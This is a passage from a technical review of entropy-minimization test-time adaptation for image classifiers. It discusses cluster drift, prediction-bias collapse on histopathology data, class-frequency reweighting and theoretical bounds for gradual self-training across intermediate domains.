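The clusters tighten in the second row and move together in the third. The fourth row shows the second row's features multiplied by three, which increases the Shift distance but not the silhouette score. Neither measure uses the target labels, so if the dogs and cats in the second row swapped places, both numbers would stay the same even though every prediction would be wrong.

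ImageNet has many classes that look alike, so Press and colleagues used 16 broad classes from an earlier study and ran k-means with 16 clusters. These classes cover about 20% of the photographs, so each must combine about a dozen of the original 1,000 classes. The measurements therefore show whether broad categories form clusters, but the cluster condition requires a cluster for each class the model predicts.

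### Two phases over 50,000 steps

The experiment used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and two similar benchmarks with other corruptions, ImageNet-C̄ and ImageNet-3DCC. Accuracy usually rose at first and later fell. Press and colleagues call the steps up to peak accuracy the first phase and the steps after it the second phase. The timing of the peak varied by dataset.

The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases in both phases, so the clusters kept tightening even while accuracy fell. The Shift distance changed little and sometimes decreased in the first phase, but it grew markedly in the second.

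In the first phase, datasets whose clusters tightened more also tended to gain more accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). In the second phase, datasets whose clusters drifted further tended to lose more accuracy (−0.79). These correlations compare datasets, so they don't show that tightening causes the gain. The severity of the shift could explain part of the first correlation, because datasets with low accuracy before adaptation also had low silhouette scores, so both measures had more room to rise.

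Part of the drift may come from growing features, as in the last row of the table. Press and colleagues argue that growing logits don't usually explain Tent's failures, because Tent doesn't train the last layer. But a fixed last layer still produces larger logits when its inputs grow, and in the ZeroSiam experiments, logits grew rapidly before a collapse.

Tight clusters also don't guarantee that the model still uses all its classes, because k-means returns 16 clusters whatever the model predicts. *CAMA* proves that once one class leads for every image in a batch, lower entropy forces up that class's average probability. This follows from the earlier result that the highest probability in a prediction with entropy H is at least e^(−H). If the average entropy is 0.1, the leading class must have an average probability of at least 90%.

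The second phase doesn't always occur. Press and colleagues report that Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had not degraded even after 100 million images. Guha Majumdar and Saha's much shorter run also showed no collapse.

### Where the errors lie

Press and colleagues compare the tightening to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in ordinary training. The features of each class contract toward their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the head's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean. Predictions are then almost certain. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses neural collapse to explain why lowering entropy can help, but adds that a distribution shift may misalign the target features with the source classes.

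Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, measured this misalignment on ImageNet-C by computing the distances between feature vectors and class weight vectors, all scaled to length 1. The feature vectors of misclassified images were far from the weight vector of their true class and closer to that of the predicted class.

This is almost true by definition, because the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The effect of severity is more informative. As Gaussian noise or snow got stronger, the gap between the two distances widened, so misclassified samples moved deeper into the wrong class's region. This is evidence against the boundary condition under severe corruption, at least as a description of where errors start.

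### Learning only from errors

The removal experiment described at the start tests the correct-majority condition more directly. Press and colleagues made seven reduced copies of their set of noisy photographs (Gaussian noise, severity 3). Each copy left out the images whose true class was among the model's top k guesses, with k between 1 and 50. They ran Tent on each copy for 1,000 steps and measured accuracy on the held-out images every ten steps.

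| Images removed | Gain on held-out images | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 points | 100% |
| True class ranked first | 10.50 points | 85% |
| True class in the top ten | 7.88 points | 64% |

The correctly classified images had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set. After they were removed, the remaining images must have averaged about 3.65, which is as uncertain as an even split among 38 classes. EATA's entropy filter, which has a threshold of 2.76 for ImageNet, would reject most images like these, but Tent learned from them. In a related test, Press and colleagues removed low-entropy images instead and found that leaving out many of them had little effect on the gain.

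The loss of correct predictions may not fully explain the smaller gains, because removing correctly predicted images also leaves fewer distinct images to learn from. A fair comparison would remove the same number of images at random.

### Whether recalibration explains the gain

Normalization recalibration could make this result much less surprising, because it uses noisy photographs and doesn't require correct predictions. Press and colleagues don't state whether their starting accuracy already included the effect of recalibration.

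Tent standardizes each batch with the batch's own statistics, and *tent.py*, a public copy of its code, does so even during evaluation. The model is therefore recalibrated to the held-out images, whichever images it adapted on. If Press and colleagues measured gains against an unadapted network, this recalibration would add the same amount to every row of the table. If it added 7 points, for example, the entropy step's own gains would be 5.38, 3.50 and 0.88 points, and removing images would look far more damaging.

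Two comparisons suggest that the starting model was already recalibrated. The first is between its 45% accuracy at severity 3 and the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) reports roughly 25% to 31% for the unadapted model on the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C, and these figures appear to be averages over the five severities. Accuracy falls as noise gets stronger, so a model with 45% at severity 3 would have at least 45% at severities 1 and 2. Those three severities alone would bring its average to at least 27%, so an unadapted model could match the reported figures only if almost all its predictions at severities 4 and 5 were wrong.

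The second comparison is of final accuracy. Starting at 45% and gaining 12.38 points gives about 57%, close to the 54.7% accuracy (45.3% error) that Niu, Wu and colleagues report for Tent on the same noise. Starting from an unadapted accuracy of about 30% would give only about 42%. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the gradient steps, though neither comparison proves it.

### What remains of the correct majority

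If so, the experiment rules out the simple version of the correct-majority condition, which requires that, before adaptation, the model correctly classify most of the images Tent adapts on.

The two-cluster example can't reproduce this result. After a shift of 1.5, its only errors are points of the lower class just to the right of the boundary. If the model adapted on those points alone, its predictions that they belong to the upper class would become more confident, and the boundary would move left into the lower cluster, increasing the error. The explanation must therefore involve something the example leaves out, such as many classes or features that change during adaptation.

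Two weaker versions of the condition could still hold. The held-out images included the roughly 45% that the model classified correctly, so many class clusters in the full target distribution probably had a correct majority. The arrangement of these clusters could affect how well an update transfers, even if their predictions didn't contribute to the update. Reporting the gain separately for classes that started with and without a correct majority would test this.

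The model may also have started to classify some of the adaptation images correctly during adaptation. With batches of 64, fewer than 430 batches would cover the remaining 55% of images, so a run of 1,000 steps would pass over them more than twice. An image corrected at an early step could then help correct others.

### Undoing a shared distortion

Another possibility is that noise distorts all features in a similar way, and that Tent partly reverses the distortion. Misclassified images would help Tent do this because they carry the same distortion as correctly classified images.

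*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* gives evidence that the distortion is shared. In a randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50, the normalization statistics hardly differed between two batches of different photographs when both batches were clean or both were noisy. They differed more between a clean batch and a noisy one, even when both contained the same photographs. The statistics therefore depend mostly on the noise rather than on what the photographs show. Recalibrating the statistics brought noisy features closer to clean ones at all five severities.

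Recalibration doesn't remove all of the distortion, however, so the gradient steps still have some to correct. Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between source and target statistics across the network's layers still correlated with error after recalibration.

The Shift distance offers only weak support for the idea that displaced clusters move back to their source positions. If Tent mainly worked this way, the distance should have fallen clearly in the first phase, but it mostly stayed about the same. In a comparison on CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues likewise found that Tent moved features further from those of the clean images.

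A distortion can also be shared without displacing the clusters. Noise might weaken a signal that distinguishes broad categories, and a larger scale γ could strengthen it again. Suppose a model has four classes, and γ multiplies a signal that separates dogs from vehicles. Two noisy photographs of spaniels have these logits:

| Photograph | γ | Spaniel | Retriever | Van | Pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
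| Used for adaptation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Used for adaptation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Held out | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Held out | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.35 |

The model classifies the first spaniel as a retriever throughout adaptation. Raising γ makes the two vehicle classes less likely, which lowers the entropy of that prediction from 1.19 to 1.10, so gradient descent raises γ. This corrects the prediction for the held-out photograph, which the model had classified as a van. The first prediction helped despite naming the wrong breed because it still identified the animal as a dog.

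This could also explain why so much of the gain remains after the top-ten removal. ImageNet includes more than 100 dog breeds, so a dog's true breed can be outside the top ten even if all ten guesses are dogs. If this is what happens, a correct majority may still matter at the level of broad categories. Removing every image whose broad category the model gets right would test this.

### Adaptation as clustering

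Press and colleagues explain the two phases by analogy with Expectation-Maximization. For a mixture of Gaussians, it starts from guessed cluster centers and alternates between two steps:

1. The E-step computes the probability that each point belongs to each cluster, given the current centers.
2. The M-step moves each center to the average of the points, weighted by those probabilities.

In the analogy, Tent's forward pass is the E-step because it estimates class probabilities, and the backward pass is the M-step because it changes the parameters to fit those estimates. The trained classifier provides good starting centers, so the first steps group the images correctly. Press and colleagues argue that in the second phase, the model overfits the target data and its features drift away from what it learned in training.

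The paper illustrates this with a simulated mixture of Gaussians in which the points themselves can move. The points converge to the right clusters if the starting centers are good. If the centers are displaced, the clustering looks good at first, but the points then settle into clusters that mix the classes.

The analogy is loose. Ordinary Expectation-Maximization keeps the points fixed and moves the centers, and no iteration can lower the likelihood of the data. That guarantee doesn't carry over to Tent, which moves the features while the head stays fixed. Press and colleagues acknowledge that both the predictions and the features change at every step.

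This difference can reverse the outcome. Let two dogs have features of 0 and 1 and two cats have features of 6 and 7. The source centers are at 7 for dogs and 13 for cats, so the shift has put both cats on the dog side of the boundary at 10. With equally weighted clusters of variance 1, ordinary Expectation-Maximization proceeds as follows:

1. All four points belong almost entirely to the dog cluster, so its center moves to 3.5.
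2. The cat center moves to about 7. All the cat probabilities are tiny, but the one at 7 is by far the largest, so it dominates the weighted average.
3. The cat cluster now takes over the points at 6 and 7. After a few more rounds, the centers settle at about 0.5 for dogs and 6.5 for cats, which is correct.

If the boundary instead stays at 10 and all the features share an offset, as in the simplified model of Tent, lowering entropy moves every point further into the dog side, so the cats stay misclassified. Moving the centers can correct these errors from the same starting position.

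Low entropy also doesn't require well-formed clusters. *Demystifying Information-Theoretic Clustering* (Ver Steeg, Galstyan and colleagues, 2014) shows this for methods that reward equal-sized clusters and low uncertainty about which cluster each point belongs to. Its example has two groups separated by a gap, one twice as large as the other. With few points, dividing the data at the gap scores better than cutting through the larger group. With more points, cutting through the larger group scores better, because only points near a cut are uncertain and they become a negligible share of the data.

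This applies only partly to Tent. Softmax predictions are uncertain for all points within a certain distance of the boundary, so a boundary that cuts through a dense group still raises entropy. But that distance shrinks as the logits grow, and the gap between groups then has less influence on where the boundary ends up.

Expectation-Maximization also penalizes points that fit no cluster, which entropy minimization doesn't do. Suppose two Gaussian clusters with variance 1 have centers at 0 and 6. A point that moves from 0 to −20 becomes even more certain to belong to the first cluster, so its entropy falls. But its log-likelihood drops by 200, because it is far from both centers. Minimizing entropy can therefore tighten clusters while moving them away from the source means, as happened in the second phase.

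Limiting how much adaptation changes the model seems to help. Press and colleagues tested methods on long image sequences in *RDumb* and report that only EATA, which penalizes parameters for moving away from their source values, avoided losing accuracy over time. Chen, Du and colleagues instead pull each feature vector toward the fixed weight vectors of several plausible classes, which they choose by distance and confidence. Their method was 14.52 points more accurate than Tent on ImageNet-C, but it also filters images by entropy, so the pull may account for only part of the difference.

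## When class clusters overlap or cross the boundary before adaptation

The drift that Press and colleagues measured builds up after Tent has improved accuracy. Nielen and colleagues trace some collapses to the state of the features before the first update. In their account, the distribution shift pushes class clusters toward each other and partway across the fixed decision boundary, so the model predicts some classes too often and others too rarely. They call this skew "prediction bias" and argue that entropy minimization amplifies it until the model predicts only one class.

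### One model at two hospitals

Their main evidence comes from WILDSCamelyon, a collection of 455,954 tissue patches for detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The patches come from five hospitals with different stains, scanners and lab procedures. According to *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022), each patch is 96 × 96 pixels, and its label records whether the central 32 × 32 pixels contain tumor.

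Nielen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalization on patches from hospital 2 and adapted it to hospital 4 or 5 by entropy minimization. They compared its predictions on held-out patches before and after adaptation, and did the same with an ImageNet model on two corruptions.

| Target data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
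| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The figures for hospital 5 show that the tumor class has no correct majority, and the model collapses there. Only 49.6% of patches are normal, but the model calls 85.0% normal. At least 35.4% of all patches must therefore be tumor patches that the model calls normal, which is at least 70% of the tumor patches.

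At hospital 4, the same subtraction gives a minimum of 26% of tumor patches on the wrong side of the boundary, so most could still have been on the correct side. The paper also reports a starting accuracy of 92.2% for this pair, which would guarantee a correct majority. However, the two figures conflict, because a 13-point excess of normal predictions means that at least 13% of predictions were wrong, while 92.2% accuracy allows only 7.8%. Whichever figure is right, most tumor patches were probably on the correct side, and adaptation stayed stable.

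Fog is harder to judge, because "geyser" is only one of 1,000 classes and three quarters of the predictions are still for other classes. But those predictions are spread over hundreds of classes, so no other class shifts the shared parameters as consistently as "geyser" does. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog looks like the steam around a geyser, which is plausible but untested.

### How the skew feeds itself

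At hospital 5, the feedback works like this:

1. The shift moves most tumor patches to the normal side of the boundary, so the model labels 85% of all patches normal.
2. Lowering entropy pushes each prediction further onto its current side. Normal predictions are far more numerous, so they dominate the average gradient.
3. All patches share the scale and shift parameters, so the update also moves many of the remaining tumor predictions toward the normal side.
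4. Some of them cross, and the next batch starts with an even larger share of normal predictions.

At hospital 4, entropy minimization instead reduced the share of normal predictions from 62.8% to 52.4%, so it doesn't amplify every skew. The direction of the change depends on which predictions have more influence within each cluster.

A growing skew in predictions doesn't always reduce accuracy either. In *DELTA*, Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023) counted predictions on CIFAR-100 images with severe Gaussian noise, where each class has 100 images. The gap between the most-predicted and least-predicted class was 956 images without adaptation and 122 after normalization recalibration. Tent widened the gap to 270 but raised accuracy from 58.0% to 62.2%. Zhao and colleagues still describe skewed updates and skewed predictions as a vicious circle, because Tent would presumably have gained more without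 the skew.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analyze a similar feedback mathematically. Their model keeps an estimated mean and variance for each of two Gaussian classes, assigns each point to the more likely class, and moves that class's estimates toward the points assigned to it. Let ε be the share of points labeled "normal" that are really tumor. The estimated normal mean moves toward the true tumor mean when

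ε > 1 − d/D

where D is the distance between the true class means and d is the distance from the estimated normal mean to the true tumor mean.

For example, suppose the true means are 0 for normal and 4 for tumor, and the estimated normal mean has already moved to 1. Then d = 3, and the estimate moves further if ε exceeds 25%. This threshold rises as the estimate moves, so a full collapse, in which a single "normal" cluster ends up covering all the data, requires ε to keep rising too. At hospital 5, ε was already at least 42% before adaptation, close to its maximum of about 50%.

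The theorem covers only the half of the loop in which growing errors merge the clusters. Hoang and colleagues don't show that merged clusters cause more errors, because they impose the rising error in their simulation by flipping correct labels. Their model also differs from Tent in moving the class centers rather than the features.

*CAMA* links the initial skew to compression, in which corruption makes the features of different images more alike. It proves that if all features lie close enough to one direction, the model assigns every image to the class whose text embedding best matches that direction. In CLIP, severe Gaussian noise raised the average cosine similarity between the features of CIFAR-10 images from 0.79 to 0.92 before adaptation. Tent then lowered average accuracy on the noise corruptions from 44.7% to 24.0%. On weather corruptions, which compressed the features much less,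 it raised accuracy from 76.5% to 84.8%. Tent collapsed on some of the CIFAR-10 corruptions in six of the seven vision-language models tested.

### Giving each predicted class equal weight

Nielen and colleagues' remedy keeps the entropy loss but divides each input's entropy by the frequency of its predicted class. For a batch of B inputs and K classes, the loss is

L = (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) / (K · P̂(ŷᵢ))

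where ŷᵢ is the predicted class of input i and P̂(k) is a running estimate of how often the model predicts class k. The estimate starts at 1/K for every class. After each batch, it becomes α times its old value plus (1 − α) times the share of class k in the new predictions, with α = 0.9 by default.

Suppose the model labels 85 of 100 patches normal and 15 tumor, and P̂ matches these shares. Each normal prediction gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85), or 0.59, and each tumor prediction gets 1/(2 × 0.15), or 3.33. Each group then has a total weight of 50, so the direction of the update now depends on the average push within each predicted class rather than on the number of patches in it.

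In the two-cluster example, this weighting can reverse a collapse. After a shift of 2.5 with tight clusters, 84% of the lower class is on the wrong side of the boundary. Without weights, "upper" predictions together push the boundary about five times as hard as "lower" ones, and it moves away from the data. With weights, "lower" predictions push about twice as hard as "upper" ones, so the boundary moves into the gap and error falls from 42% to 0.003%. Weighting can therefore work even when most of a class is misclassified, provided the classes are equally common and the model still assigns some inputs to that class.

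Before the 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues had already weighted each input by the inverse of a running class frequency, though they averaged predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted labels. Nielen and colleagues don't cite them. On the noisy CIFAR-100 images, the weights reduced the gap between the most-predicted and least-predicted class from 270 to 122 and raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.9%. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) applies a similar correction to models that label every pixel as foreground or background. It selects confident pixels from each predicted class and gives the two classes equal total weight in the loss.

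Nielen and colleagues tested their version on four medical datasets and ImageNet-C. The table shows their ResNet results in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the per-class accuracies.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Tent | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILDSCamelyon (five hospitals) | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
| Histopantum (tumors in four organs) | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| MammoBench (mammograms) | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
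| GliomaMRI (three kinds of brain tumor) | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 31.4% | 32.2% | 49.7% |

The ImageNet-C figure uses α = 0.99. With the default of 0.9, accuracy was 48.8%.

Tent slightly raised average accuracy on WILDSCamelyon, but it helped on some hospital pairs and hurt on others. Nielen and colleagues report that its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, on a substantial fraction of the 20 pairs. Three pairs started at between 62% and 64%. If those three alone had fallen to 50%, the other 17 would have had to rise from an average of 91.7% to 94.6% to produce the overall gain. The reweighted loss did not collapse on any of the 20 pairs.

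### Mixed, or only displaced?

Changing the weights prevented these collapses, which is good evidence that they happen because one predicted class dominates. It is weaker evidence that the clusters had merged. In the two-cluster example, a shift of 2.5 makes the model assign 92% of the data to the upper class, even though a wide gap still separates the classes.

A successful correction also doesn't prove that there is a gap between the clusters. With the wide clusters from the same example (shift 1.5, spread 2.5), ordinary entropy minimization raised the error from 25% to 50%. The weighted loss would settle at the best boundary even though the density peaks there, because balanced weights pull the boundary toward equal numbers of predictions for each class. But the overlap would still leave an error of 21%. Accuracy after adaptation is therefore more informative than whether the model recovered.

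On WILDSCamelyon that level is 96.5%, close to the 98.6% to 99.0% that the models reach on held-out patches from their own hospitals. If the shift had irreversibly mixed normal and tumor tissue, no adjustment of the normalization layers could have recovered this much. The shift probably moved the classes but left them distinguishable. But the normalization layers are spread through the network, so adjusting them might have restored a separation that the final features had lost.

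The AUROC of the tumor scores helps with that uncertainty because it measures how reliably the model ranks tumor patches above normal ones. Before adaptation, it already averaged 97.0% over the hospital pairs. If both classes' scores followed Gaussians with the same spread, moving the threshold alone would give an accuracy of about 91%, compared with the model's 87.4%. Reweighting raised the AUROC to 98.8%, so adaptation seems to have improved the ranking as well as the position of the boundary. These are averages, however, and the ranking at hospital 5 could have been worse.

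Tent lowered the AUROC to 93.9%. Nielen and colleagues attribute the drop to the entropy loss, which they say produces high confidence indiscriminately. AUROC depends only on how the patches are ranked, and uniformly larger logits would not change that ranking, so Tent must have reordered some patches or made many scores too extreme to tell apart.

On the mammograms, by contrast, the model's AUROC was only 61.3% before adaptation, and reweighting raised accuracy by just 3.3 points, to 62.7%. Correcting the skew helps little when the scores barely distinguish the classes. The model was also weak on its source data, with average held-out accuracies of 69% to 76%, so the shift isn't the only reason for the overlap.

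Another experiment also suggests displacement between hospitals. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) reports that an unadapted network was 55.8% accurate on Camelyon17, the source of WILDSCamelyon. Recalibrating the normalization statistics, which uses no predictions, raised accuracy to 84.0%. Training on pseudo-labels gave 90.6%.

Compression in vision-language models doesn't have to mix the classes either. Suppose cats have a feature of −1 and dogs +1, with the boundary at 0. If a corruption shrinks these values to −0.1 and +0.1 and then adds 0.5, the model classifies every image as a dog, but a boundary at 0.5 would still separate the classes perfectly. *CAMA* proposes a method that keeps the average prediction close to an estimate of the true class mix while lowering entropy. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions where Tent reduced CLIP's accuracy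 from 43.7% to 23.1%, this method raised it to 70.2%. Much of the class information had therefore survived the corruption.

Both papers illustrate merging with two-dimensional plots, which can't establish whether the clusters actually merged. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that t-SNE, a common way to draw such plots, can produce the same picture of clear clusters from strongly separated data and from data with almost no separation. It can also draw well-separated clusters as a single cluster. Nielen and colleagues used t-SNE for one figure and a related technique, UMAP, for another. They colored the predicted regions by fitting a nearest-neighbor classifier to the two-dimensional points, so the borders shown aren't the model's decision boundary. *CAMA*'s plot includes only correctly classified images, which leaves out those most likely to have crossed into another class.

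A much better test would be to train a linear probe on the features before adaptation, using labels from hospital 5, and measure its accuracy on held-out patches. An accuracy near 96% would mean the shift had only displaced the classes, while one near the original head's 64% would suggest real mixing in the final features. All patches from one tissue slide should go in the same part of the split, as with corrupted versions of one photograph.

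Nielen and colleagues tested a rival explanation, in which a few images with very large gradients cause the collapse. They measured every image's gradient before adaptation, divided the images into groups by gradient size, and adapted a separate model on each group. The models performed about equally, both where adaptation normally succeeds and where it fails. They conclude that the large gradients Niu and colleagues saw before collapse are a symptom of it. The test rules out large initial gradients as the cause, but it doesn't rule out gradients that become large during adaptation.

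Entropy filtering can also be seen as a way to remove many wrong predictions from the update, because many of the high-entropy images near the boundary after a shift have just crossed it. This explanation fits the hospital case better than it fits the results of Press and colleagues, whose model learned well from high-entropy errors.

### Unbalanced streams and batches of one

Weighting the predicted classes equally makes the most sense when the true classes are equally common. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that, without labels, a skew caused by collapse looks the same as a skew in the data.

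Suppose a batch contains 100 tumor patches and the model classifies 90 correctly. If P̂ matches the predictions, the 10 errors receive as much total weight as the 90 correct patches. The harm from this weighting also depends on how much the clusters overlap. If 90% of the data belonged to the upper class in the example with wide clusters, the weighted loss would pull the boundary into the middle of that class and produce an error of about 41%, compared with 10% from always predicting the upper class. With tight clusters, the boundary could stay in the gap between them.

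Nielen and colleagues tested this weakness on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a stream in which one class dominates each batch. They also tested batches of a single image. The table shows accuracy for a vision transformer.

| Method | Ordinary stream | One class at a time | Batches of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.8% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 51.9% | 53.0% | 51.7% |
| Reweighted, α = 0.9 | 64.4% | 42.2% | 55.9% |
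| Reweighted, α = 0.99 | 64.9% | 56.2% | 58.2% |
| DeYO | 61.8% | 62.4% | 61.8% |

With the default setting, reweighting loses almost all of its benefit when classes arrive one at a time and does much worse than Tent. A longer memory helps because P̂ then averages over more classes. The ResNet was less sensitive, reaching 38.2% on the same stream with the shorter memory and 46.8% with the longer one, compared with 30.3% for Tent.

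With batches of one, if P̂ came only from the current image, the predicted class would always have a frequency of 1, so every image would get the same weight and the method would reduce to Tent. The running average prevents this only if it covers enough images. Suppose the model predicts "geyser" for 25.5% of images and every other class very rarely. Each new prediction adds 1 − α to the estimated frequency of its class before the loss is computed. With α = 0.9, a very rare class has an estimated frequency of at least 0.1 when its image enters the loss, so that image gets only about three times the weight of one predicted as "geyser", compared with about 24 times when α = 0.99.

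The frequency estimate can also miss a severe imbalance. Jang and Chung tracked the average predicted probabilities of a recalibrated network while they made one class increasingly common in each part of the stream. The average moved away from an even distribution until that class was 20 times as common as each of the others. Once the ratio passed 50, the average moved back toward an even distribution because the individual predictions had become so uncertain. Zhao and colleagues' weights depend directly on such probabilities. Counting predicted labels, as Nielen and colleagues do, should be less affected by low confidence, but the counts still include the network's wrong predictions.

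Better weights can't fix bad normalization statistics either. When Zhao and colleagues grouped images of the same class together in a CIFAR-100-C stream, Tent reached 49.7% accuracy, and reweighting alone raised this only to 50.6%. Combining reweighting with normalization statistics averaged over many batches raised it to 68.5%.

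## Gradual shift and self-training through intermediate domains

Reweighting can recover a class after most of it has crossed the decision boundary. Another option is to adapt before that happens. In the two-cluster example, entropy minimization collapsed after a single shift of 2.5, but the same shift is harmless when split into two steps of 1.25 with adaptation after each.

After the first step, the clusters are centered at −0.75 and 3.25, so 93% of the lower class is still on the correct side of the boundary at 0. Descent then moves the boundary to the valley at 1.25. The second step moves the clusters to 0.5 and 4.5. Their positions relative to the new boundary are the same as after the first step, so 93% of the lower class is again on the correct side. Descent then moves the boundary to 2.5, its best position.

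| Steps | Shift per step | Lower class correct before each adaptation | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 93% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.003% |

The total shift could be much larger than 2.5, as long as each step is small. But small steps only preserve the correct majority. They don't help if the clusters overlap so much that no valley separates them.

### Gradual self-training

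The data that make small steps possible are intermediate domains, datasets whose distributions lie between source and target. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyzed a simple way to use them, called gradual self-training:

1. Train a classifier on labeled source data.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label to every example in the first intermediate domain.
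3. Train a new classifier on those pseudo-labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each later domain in order, ending with the target, and always use the newest classifier to assign the labels.

For two classes, the classifier for domain t is

θₜ = argmin Σ ℓ(M_θ(x), sign M_θₜ₋₁(x))

where the sum runs over the unlabeled examples x in that domain, M_θ(x) is the classifier's score and ℓ is the training loss. Like Tent, this procedure needs no source data once the first classifier exists. Unlike Tent, it keeps the pseudo-labels fixed while the new classifier trains, and it can change every parameter.

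### Why errors can multiply

Kumar and colleagues measure the size of a step with the Wasserstein-infinity distance, the smallest ρ for which moving every point of one distribution by at most ρ can produce the other. They compute it separately for each class and take the larger value, so a small distance means neither class has moved far. This rules out the two classes trading places in a single step, which would be undetectable from the unlabeled data alone.

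The classifiers are linear, with a score w·x + b and a weight vector no longer than R. A point whose score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1 therefore lies at least 1/R from the boundary. Each step between domains must be smaller than this margin (ρ < 1/R). Every domain must also have some linear classifier that separates the classes well, and the share of each class must stay the same across domains.

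The loss in their theorem is the ramp loss. It is 0 for a correct prediction with a score of at least 1, rises linearly to 1 as the point approaches the boundary, and stays at 1 for every wrong prediction. After one step of self-training,

new loss ≤ [2/(1 − ρR)] × old loss + α* + a term proportional to 1/√n

where α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier can reach on the new domain and n is the number of unlabeled examples. The multiplying factor arises as follows:

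1. A point can be on the wrong side after the shift only if its loss before the shift was at least 1 − ρR. The share of wrong pseudo-labels is therefore at most the old loss divided by 1 − ρR.
2. No point can contribute more than 1 to the loss. Replacing true labels with pseudo-labels therefore raises the best classifier's loss by at most the share of wrong ones.
3. The new classifier fits the pseudo-labels at least as well as that classifier does. Scoring it on the true labels adds at most the same share again, which gives the factor of 2.

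Suppose the old loss is 1%, each step is half the margin, α* is zero and data are unlimited. At most 2% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, so the new loss is at most 4%. The bound is 16% after two steps, 64% after three and over 100% after four. Even tiny steps don't prevent this growth, because the bound at least doubles with each one.

To show that this growth can occur, Kumar and colleagues construct sequences of domains in which the loss doubles every two steps until it reaches 50%, even with unlimited unlabeled data. Starting from 1%, that takes 14 steps. Self-training can also double the loss once when the data haven't shifted.

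Direct adaptation has no comparable guarantee. In another of the paper's examples, the source classifier is perfect on the source but misclassifies every example after two steps of shift, and self-training directly on the target corrects none of these errors. Gradual self-training stays perfect in this example if data are unlimited, because zero loss multiplied by any factor is still zero. A wide gap between the classes therefore matters more over many steps than over one.

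The bounded loss is essential to the proof. With the common hinge loss, which keeps rising as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, a few distant points with wrong pseudo-labels can dominate training. Kumar and colleagues give a case where the classifier is wrong on every example after two self-training steps with this loss. They still recommend the hinge loss in practice because it is easier to optimize.

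### When errors don't accumulate

A second theorem shows that each step can remove the errors left by the previous one. Its two classes are round Gaussian clouds centered at +μ and −μ. The data are therefore centered, as they would be after mean subtraction, and the main risk is that the line joining the classes rotates.

The theorem requires each center to stay at least a distance B from the origin and to move by at most B/4 per step. The first classifier must point in nearly the right direction, and each update must minimize the loss over nearby weights only, because the loss also has bad minima further away. Under these conditions and with unlimited data, every step ends at the most accurate classifier for the current domain, however many steps there are.

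This theorem is closer to entropy minimization than the margin theorem is. In it, the learner minimizes the average of a function φ(|w·x|) that falls as points move away from the boundary, with a limit on the length of w. Binary entropy also falls away from the boundary, so the theorem appears to cover it. However, Kumar and colleagues assume that the optimizer finds the best nearby weights and don't prove that gradient descent does so.

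### What makes the classifier move

A new classifier trained on the old one's pseudo-labels can simply reproduce the old predictions unless something prevents it. The old classifier already fits all of these labels, since it produced them. Multiplying its weights by a large number makes the training loss almost zero without changing any predictions, just as scaling up the logits lowers entropy without correcting any errors.

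Regularization limits the size of a classifier's weights, so the classifier cannot keep reducing its loss by scaling them up. It can reduce the loss further only by moving the boundary away from the data, into the gap between the class clusters.

Hard labels are also important. A hard label names one class, while a soft label keeps the old classifier's probabilities. If the old classifier gives a class a probability of 0.7, it already fits a soft label of 0.7 as well as possible, so the gradient is zero. A hard label of 1 differs from the classifier's prediction by 0.3, so the gradient is not zero and the classifier can still learn from the example.

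Entropy minimization avoids this standstill without hard labels because its gradient also includes the change in the prediction that serves as the label. However, this gradient is small near the boundary. At a logit of 0.3, its magnitude is 0.073, compared with 0.43 for a hard label. At a logit of 3, entropy has the larger gradient, 0.136 compared with 0.047. Results for gradual self-training may therefore not carry over to Tent, even on the same sequence of domains.

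Kumar and colleagues tested both ingredients on three datasets, starting all versions from the same kind of unregularized source model. They regularized the neural networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and batch normalization.

| Version | Gaussian classes | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized, soft labels | 90.5% | 44.1% | 80.1% |
| Unregularized, hard labels | 84.6% | 45.8% | 76.5% |
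| Regularized, hard labels | 99.3% | 83.8% | 82.6% |

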